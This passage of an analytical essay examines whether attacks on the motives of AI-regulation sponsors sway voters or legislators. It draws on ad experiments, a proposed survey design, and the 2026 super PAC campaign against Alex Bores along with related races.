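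The studies closest to a fight over a bill concern ballot measures, where voters judge a policy rather than a person. *Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie 2020) varied the funder named in real advertisements about ballot measures. People generally supported or rejected a measure according to how credible they found its donor. A vague campaign name could hide an untrusted donor and make the argument more persuasive, though in three of the six cases it made no difference. Lesenyie's example of the practice is a 2010 California measure whose supporters raised $46.5 million, nearly all from the utility Pacific Gas & Electric.

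This work suggests that if voters care who funds a measure, telling them that a distrusted donor is behind SB 1047 could reduce support for the bill. It also suggests that the bill's supporters could respond by pointing out that technology investors fund the group making the accusation, since voters may then discount it.

### Why the results do not transfer to legislators

None of these participants had any power over a bill. One extra sentence about a donor should matter less to legislators, who have staff and months of lobbying to draw on, though it could still make them cautious about backing a bill that looks suspect. We can't tell from these experiments whether either happens, and running the same test on legislators wouldn't help much. Even if all 120 California legislators took part, in two groups of 60, the test could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 26 points.

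The effect of a single exposure is also a poor guide to the effect of a whole campaign. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured the effect of one more advertisement in a race where hundreds of thousands had already run. A year of repetition could matter if the effects added up, but earlier research suggests they fade quickly.

### An experiment that would settle the opinion question

A decisive test would randomly assign likely voters to six groups and give them all the same neutral description of a real bill, including who had promoted it.

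| | No reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | Description only | Description and reply |
| Motive attack | "Effective altruist donors are behind this bill" | Same attack and reply |
| Substantive objection | "This bill will drive startups out of the state" | Same objection and reply |

The reply should be identical in all three rows, or a difference might come from the reply's wording. The funder experiments suggest using a plain list of who pays for the opposition. Researchers would then ask whether people support the bill, and ask again a week or two later to see whether any effect lasts. They should write several versions of each attack and pick one at random for each person, because Hewitt and colleagues found that the effects of individual advertisements commonly differ from the average by half or more. The attacks should also be accurate, because testing the false claim that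 developers would go to jail would measure something other than the effect of attacking motives.

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Three points is a sensible target, as it would turn the 62–25 lead in the September poll into 59–28. Near 50 percent support, the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.25. With the usual standards (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size), each group needs 2 × 0.25 × 2.8² ÷ 0.03², or 4,356 people. Six groups would need about 26,000 people. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split in half, could reliably detect only effects of about nine points or more.

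Some questions need larger samples. Testing whether the reply works three points better against a motive attack than against a substantive objection would take about 8,700 people per group, because each of the four groups compared adds sampling error. Testing the effective altruism, doomer and capture charges separately would take four more groups of 4,356, or about 44,000 people in all. Detecting a one-point effect, which is closer to what most advertisements achieve, would take nine times the basic sample. Asking people about AI regulation some days beforehand would reduce all these figures. If the earlier answers explained half of the variation in the later ones, the basic design would need 13,000 people.

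Dowling and colleagues paid each participant 40 cents in 2016. At that rate, 26,000 people would cost about $10,500. A representative panel costs far more per person, and a single state may not have enough panel members, so researchers might have to use a national sample. Even so, the cost would be small compared with Leading the Future's promised $100 million.

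## Elections in which sponsors of AI bills were attacked

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026 is the closest thing to a full-scale test of attacks on an AI bill's sponsor. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state AI laws, spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher by roughly 39 percent to 35 percent. But Lasher, also an Assembly member, had co-sponsored the same law, so Bores did not lose to an opponent of AI regulation.

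Bores entered the race in October 2025 to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after 34 years in the House. The district covers the middle of Manhattan, where Democrats outnumber Republicans seven to one, so the primary decides who goes to Congress. Bores had been in the Assembly only since 2023. His main rivals were Lasher, who had worked for Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy; and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Donald Trump.

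### The advertisements against Bores

Leading the Future worked through Think Big, its super PAC for Democratic races. Reporters described six main messages.

| When | Charge against Bores | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | His bill would crush innovation and cost jobs, and groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried back him | Substantive, then motive |
| January 2026 | He made money at Palantir building technology for immigration enforcement | His past work |
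| February 2026 | Palantir employees are donating to his campaign | His past work and his donors |
| March 2026 | Bankman-Fried's associates are paying for his campaign | Motive |
| May 2026 | He has not been honest about why he left Palantir | His past work |
| By June 2026 | Corporate interests have "bought and sold" him | Motive |

CNN's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, by Gold, presented the first advertisement as criticism of Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level, which fits most of the script. But the narrator also called Bores "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", according to the transcript quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. On screen, Think Big showed a newspaper story about "proponents of effective altruism" attending a fundraiser that Bores had co-hosted, then a picture of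 Bankman-Fried as a prisoner, according to Politico Magazine's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). The fundraiser was for Governor Hochul, who was deciding on the RAISE Act at the time, so the accusation also reflected on her.

Leading the Future therefore did use the effective altruism charge on voters, in the form most likely to work on people who had never heard of the movement. Voters understand "convicted felon" without explanation, and far more Americans know Bankman-Fried's name than can describe effective altruism.

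Think Big's January advertisement attacked Bores over his former job, not AI policy. It accused him of "building and selling the tech for ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). Bores had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data-analysis company with an ICE contract, but said that he never worked on that contract and that he quit over it. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that his campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's donors, but Josh Vlasto, who helps run the group, said that Lonsdale had given only to its Republican arm.

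This was probably the most damaging charge. It came while federal agents' killings of two people in Minneapolis were in the news. *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (2026), a column defending Bores, says the advertisement might have made its writer think twice about him if she had lived in the district. Think Big spent $326,000 on it, nearly three times what it spent on the first. Vlasto told Politico Magazine, "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," and said the group would run whichever campaign was most effective.

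In March the group again attacked Bores over Bankman-Fried, with printed material that tied him to Bankman-Fried's old donor network (Grigera Naón, 2026, *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*). One mailer claimed that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress" and put their contributions at more than $100,000. TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores* reported that state election filings confirm the figure. Candidates for Congress report their donations to a federal agency, so the state filings probably concern his Assembly campaigns, and the mailer's "for Congress" looks like an exaggeration. The money also came from people in Bankman-Fried's circle, not from him.

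The May advertisement questioned Bores's reason for leaving Palantir. In February, Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) had reported an allegation from his time there, so the question had a basis outside AI policy. Any voters he lost over that allegation would not show how people respond to attacks on a bill's sponsors.

### What the group kept for reporters

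Vlasto used the labels "doomer" and "effective altruist" much more often with journalists than his group did with voters. He told Politico Magazine that Bores was "part of this 'doomer' ecosystem" and told City & State that Bores wanted to please "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". In a statement to The Verge, he listed the "Effective Altruist community" among the interests that he said had bought Bores (Nguyen 2026, *AI tried to bury this politician*). In the advertisements that reporters described, the spoken charges were about Bankman-Fried, Palantir and corporate money.

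The Bores campaign claimed that some mailers did use the insult. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the campaign mocking the group for sending grievances from "tech Twitter" on glossy paper to Manhattanites who had never heard the word "doomer". The campaign had an interest in making its opponents look silly. If its description is right, the group tried the label on voters at least once, but there is no sign that it became a main theme.

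Dean Ball had made a similar choice for his newspaper readers in 2024. Professional opponents of these bills seem to have judged that the labels meant little outside the technology world. Leading the Future's choices, the only evidence of what it thought would work, suggest that it expected voters to respond to names they already disliked.

### "Bought and sold"

The last theme was a version of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic. Vlasto said that the company, its investors and the "dark money groups" it funded were funding Bores so that they could control AI regulation.

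Anthropic announced in February that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose affiliated super PACs backed Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, funded another super PAC, You Can Push Back. A third, Dream NYC, began with a large donation from one Anthropic employee. Anthropic's staff also gave Bores's campaign $186,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. OpenAI's staff gave it $57,500, even though the company's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to the effort to defeat Bores.

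The timing counts against the word "bought", because the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, eight months before Anthropic's donation. Much of the later money was also a response to the attacks. Larsen told Newsday (2026) that his decision to get involved "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who want regulation. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future, and said his group had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Vlasto replied that Anthropic's circle had supported Bores from the start. He had some grounds for this, since Bores raised about $420,000 from people affiliated with AI safety groups and $364,000 from employees of major AI companies in the last quarter of 2025.

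Leading the Future had thus helped to create the evidence for its own accusation. By June, three super PACs with ties to Anthropic or its investors were backing Bores. At a televised debate on 4 June, Lasher accused him of telling "half the story" by complaining about one AI company's money while another's was helping him (Izaguirre 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Schlossberg argued that Bores's style of regulation was a "dream come true" for technology companies. Three of the five commercials in one break during the debate were about Bores, and the first was Think Big's "bought and sold" advertisement.

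This is the clearest case of politicians repeating a charge about the motives of an AI bill's sponsor. Neither the committee hearings nor the governors' messages contain anything like it. Lasher could have made the point without Vlasto, because the spending was public and candidates usually criticise their rivals' donors. He also kept supporting the RAISE Act while using the charge against its sponsor, which suggests that an attack on a sponsor's backers can hurt the sponsor without hurting the bill.

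### The polls

All the public polls before late May came from groups with a stake in the race. In March, Public First and Leading the Future each gave a poll to Transformer, which published them alongside one from Conway's campaign in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

| Date | Who paid for the poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Public First (for Bores) | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
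| March 2026 | Leading the Future (against Bores) | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| March 2026 | Conway's campaign | 11% | Not reported | 25% | Not reported |
| Mid-May 2026 | Conway's campaign | Narrowly ahead | | | |
| Mid-May 2026 | A pro-Bores super PAC | Narrowly ahead | | | |
| 21 May 2026 | Emerson College (independent) | Two points behind Lasher | | | |
| 23 June 2026 | Result | 35% | 39% | Distant third | |

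The lower March figure, 11 percent, is more believable because Conway's campaign got the same result and had no reason to help Leading the Future. Bores had probably been lower in the autumn. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved. Calvin was on Bores's side, but Weigel also wrote in November 2025 that Bores had been far from the front of the field when the group targeted him.

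Conway's two polls are the best to compare, since one campaign paid for both. In them, Bores went from 14 points behind Schlossberg to a narrow lead in about two months. Think Big aired ads against him during that time and slowed its spending only at the end of April. The attacks did not stop him from rising. It is harder to say whether they helped him, because groups supporting him had been advertising since February.

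### The money

The attackers began with a large advantage and lost it by June.

| Date | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $600,000 |
| Around the start of June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Primary day, 23 June | $8.15 million | $19.4 million |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), the next two rows from Transformer, and the final rows from Nguyen's *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (2026). Think Big's federal filing for 8 June shows that it had spent about $6.5 million against Bores in 2026 by that day (Think Big, 2026). Estimates of Public First's share of the supporting money range from $11 million to $15 million.

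About $14 million of the support for Bores appeared after the start of June, compared with roughly $4 million of new attacks. Bores still made no visible gain. He was two points behind Lasher in the Emerson poll and finished four points behind. This fits the small effects in the advertising experiments. It also makes it less likely that the attacks alone decided the race, unless negative advertisements work far better per dollar than positive ones, which the experiments did not find.

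Other groups also spent money on the race. A super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Hell Gate's *Here Comes the Super PAC Tsunami* reported that Nuestro PAC, which mobilises Latino voters, spent nearly $2 million against Lasher, and that the PAC's earlier donors included Sam Bankman-Fried. Counting the AI groups, about $21 million was spent in ways that could help Bores and about $18 million in ways that could hurt him, a much closer balance than the AI groups' spending alone suggests.

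### Why Bores lost

Many people in the race thought the attacks had helped Bores. Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group "was in cahoots with him", according to the Politico report *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026). The strategist Lis Smith told Nguyen that few people had known Bores before the AI companies went after him. Bores's spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, said the campaign had expected to work hard to make voters care about AI regulation, but then Leading the Future started doing that work for it. Our Revolution, a group founded by Bernie Sanders, backed Bores, though he was not an obvious left-wing candidate. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the spending against him was "in its way, a credential".

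The campaign's best evidence was an internal poll in which voters who had received negative information about Bores were more inclined to support him. If the pollster gave that information to a random half of the sample, the poll was an experiment and its result is quite persuasive. If the voters had seen the super PAC's advertisements at home, the result might only mean that the super PAC had targeted politically active Democrats who already leaned toward him. The campaign also chose which results to share.

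Supporters of AI regulation had a reason to play down the defeat. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress said, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," in Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. He had a point, since the publicity did not win Bores the seat, and the attacks could have raised his profile and still lost him the last few points. A switch of two percent of voters from Lasher to Bores would have erased the four-point defeat. Tests of advertisements in lower-profile races suggest that an effect of that size is possible. The most likely cause would be the charge about Palantir or the one about Anthropic's money, because Think Big and Bores's rivals were pressing those near the end.

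Lasher's own strengths are a simpler explanation. He had been Hochul's policy director and had endorsements from her, Nadler and Bloomberg. In March, when three polls gave very different results, prediction markets already had him well ahead. His share rose from between 6 and 19 percent to 39 percent, a bigger gain than Bores's, without money from either AI faction. Both men seem to have gained as Schlossberg lost support. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) described the result as a vote for known candidates whom people felt they could rely on.

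AI may not have been on many voters' minds. Nguyen cited an informal canvass by The New Yorker, which found people in the district just as concerned about the cost of living, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people.

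The attacks probably left Bores better off than if the industry had ignored him. Without Leading the Future, he would have been a little-known legislator running against a Kennedy and the incumbent's chosen successor, with much less than $19 million of outside help. Some of the advertisements may have cost him votes, but the press coverage and donations they prompted seem to have helped him more, though not enough to beat Lasher.

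The result was not a verdict on the RAISE Act either. Carson said before the vote that his side would "win either way", because Lasher was also good on AI. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote afterwards that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher also wanted a moratorium on data centres. On the night he won, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Vlasto's statement that evening did not mention Bores by name.

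### Wiener and Fiefia

Two other legislators who had carried frontier-AI bills also ran for higher office in 2026, and both did better than Bores.

| Legislator | Bill | Contest | Attacks over AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | RAISE Act | Democratic primary for the US House, June | About $8 million from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Scott Wiener, California | SB 1047 and SB 53 | US House, November | No comparable campaign | Won |
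| Doug Fiefia, Utah | HB 286 | Republican primary for the Utah Senate, June | White House pressure over his bill | Won the nomination |

According to Gage, Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's former San Francisco seat with support from Public First. He had been the main target of the 2024 articles about effective altruists and doomers, so any lasting damage from those charges should have shown up in his election. But San Francisco is about as safe for Democrats as Manhattan, and voters there had known him for years as a state senator with a long record on housing. Leading the Future did not target him as it had Bores. Gage lists three competitive general-election contests that the group entered, and Wiener's is not among them. His victory shows that a reputation for EA-backed bills did not stop a strong candidate from winning, but it doesn't show how he would have done against $8 million of advertising.

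Fiefia won the Republican nomination for a Utah Senate seat on 23 June, the same day Bores lost. Axios wrote that he had "won election", but the vote was a primary. It reported White House pressure over HB 286 but no super PAC advertising against him. Fiefia attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" donors during his campaign. Republican primary voters in a strongly Republican state evidently did not punish him for defying a Republican White House over AI. But state legislative primaries are small and local, and many of his voters may never have heard of the dispute.

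### The super PACs in November

AI groups spent money on many more races in the general election, but none provided a second test of an attack on a bill's author. Gage counted $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs over the whole cycle, and the writer Molly White's tracker put it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race.

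Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and party explains almost all of the results. The table counts the candidates Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (for stricter AI rules) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future (against most state rules) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

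The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. Public First, which had the stricter position on AI, lost because it had backed the Republican in a Democratic year. Its Democratic candidates all won and almost all its others lost, so the totals are weak evidence of public opinion on AI regulation.

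Two newer groups opposed candidates they associated with the AI industry's money: Guardrails Alliance, which unions and technology workers fund, and Tomorrow Together, which former Democratic campaign staff run. All ten of the candidates they opposed lost. Nine were Republicans, and one, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, was on both groups' lists. These groups also attacked their opponents' motives, but they targeted the industry's allies rather than sponsors of AI bills. Gage warned that the effect of their money is hard to separate from the wave.

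Super PACs can also raise their win rates by choosing races their candidates are likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, so its spokesman could advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. Leading the Future's safe seats would have improved its average in the same way.

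### Whether the spending frightened legislators

The attacks on Bores may have been meant more to warn other legislators than to defeat him. Adam Billen of Encode told Politico Magazine that the first two advertisements worked as a pair, the first making clear that Bores's offence was regulating AI and the second showing how unpleasant the punishment would be. Kovacevich, on the opposing side, also thought both networks' strategies were partly meant to send politicians a signal. White told NPR that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

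The timing supports them. When Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act in December, Think Big had bought only its first advertisement, for nearly $120,000. It spent more than 98 percent of the money after the law was settled, in a version that Leading the Future had accepted. That spending could no longer change the bill, but it could keep Bores out of Congress and serve as a warning to anyone considering a similar bill.

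Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House, belongs to a group of about 20 state legislators who work on technology and keep in regular touch. She told Politico Magazine that they were watching Bores's race, that it was "terrifying" and that "we're all pretty nervous". The New Republic reported that after the primary, some people feared politicians would become even more reluctant to regulate AI.

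Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act comes closest to a case of a bill being weakened out of fear, but ordinary lobbying explains it better. The first advertisement included a reminder of her own fundraiser, which makes fear a slightly more likely motive than the jobs argument alone would. In Utah, the pressure on HB 286 came from the White House, not from campaign money. No legislator seems to have said publicly that the super PAC's money led them to drop or weaken a bill.

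Frightened legislators would have little reason to admit it, so the lack of such admissions is weak evidence that the attacks frightened no one. The statements of those who did speak are slightly better evidence. Priestley said that the industry's pressure had made members of her group want to help one another. Fiefia promised to continue his work on AI in the Utah Senate. Lasher, who had seen up close what happened to Bores, promised to regulate AI in Congress.

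The threat also became less credible after June. According to Politico, a person familiar with the group's strategy thought it unlikely to run another such negative campaign against a candidate. Carson said he would welcome one, and suggested Colorado, where Manny Rutinel was running for Congress on a platform of regulating AI. Gage does not list that contest among Leading the Future's competitive races, and Rutinel won. By October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The precedent behind the strategy had weakened as well. Fairshake took credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and politicians in both parties took this as a warning. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, but he won.

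Leading the Future had ample money. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it still had $31 million in July, while the two main Public First super PACs had less than $2 million between them. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million and said it was planning for 2028. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) described AI groups also moving into state races, where defeating one candidate can cost much less and where legislators write most of the AI bills. Meta was funding super PACs concerned with AI policy in Texas and California, and Google had joined it in funding one aimed at the California legislature.

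If this spending deters anyone, it will mostly do so by keeping legislators from introducing bills. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the AI bills that legislators such as Priestley's colleagues introduced before November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores, with those they introduced in 2026 and 2027. The comparison would have to allow for Trump's executive order against state AI laws, which came a month later and gave legislators another reason to hesitate.
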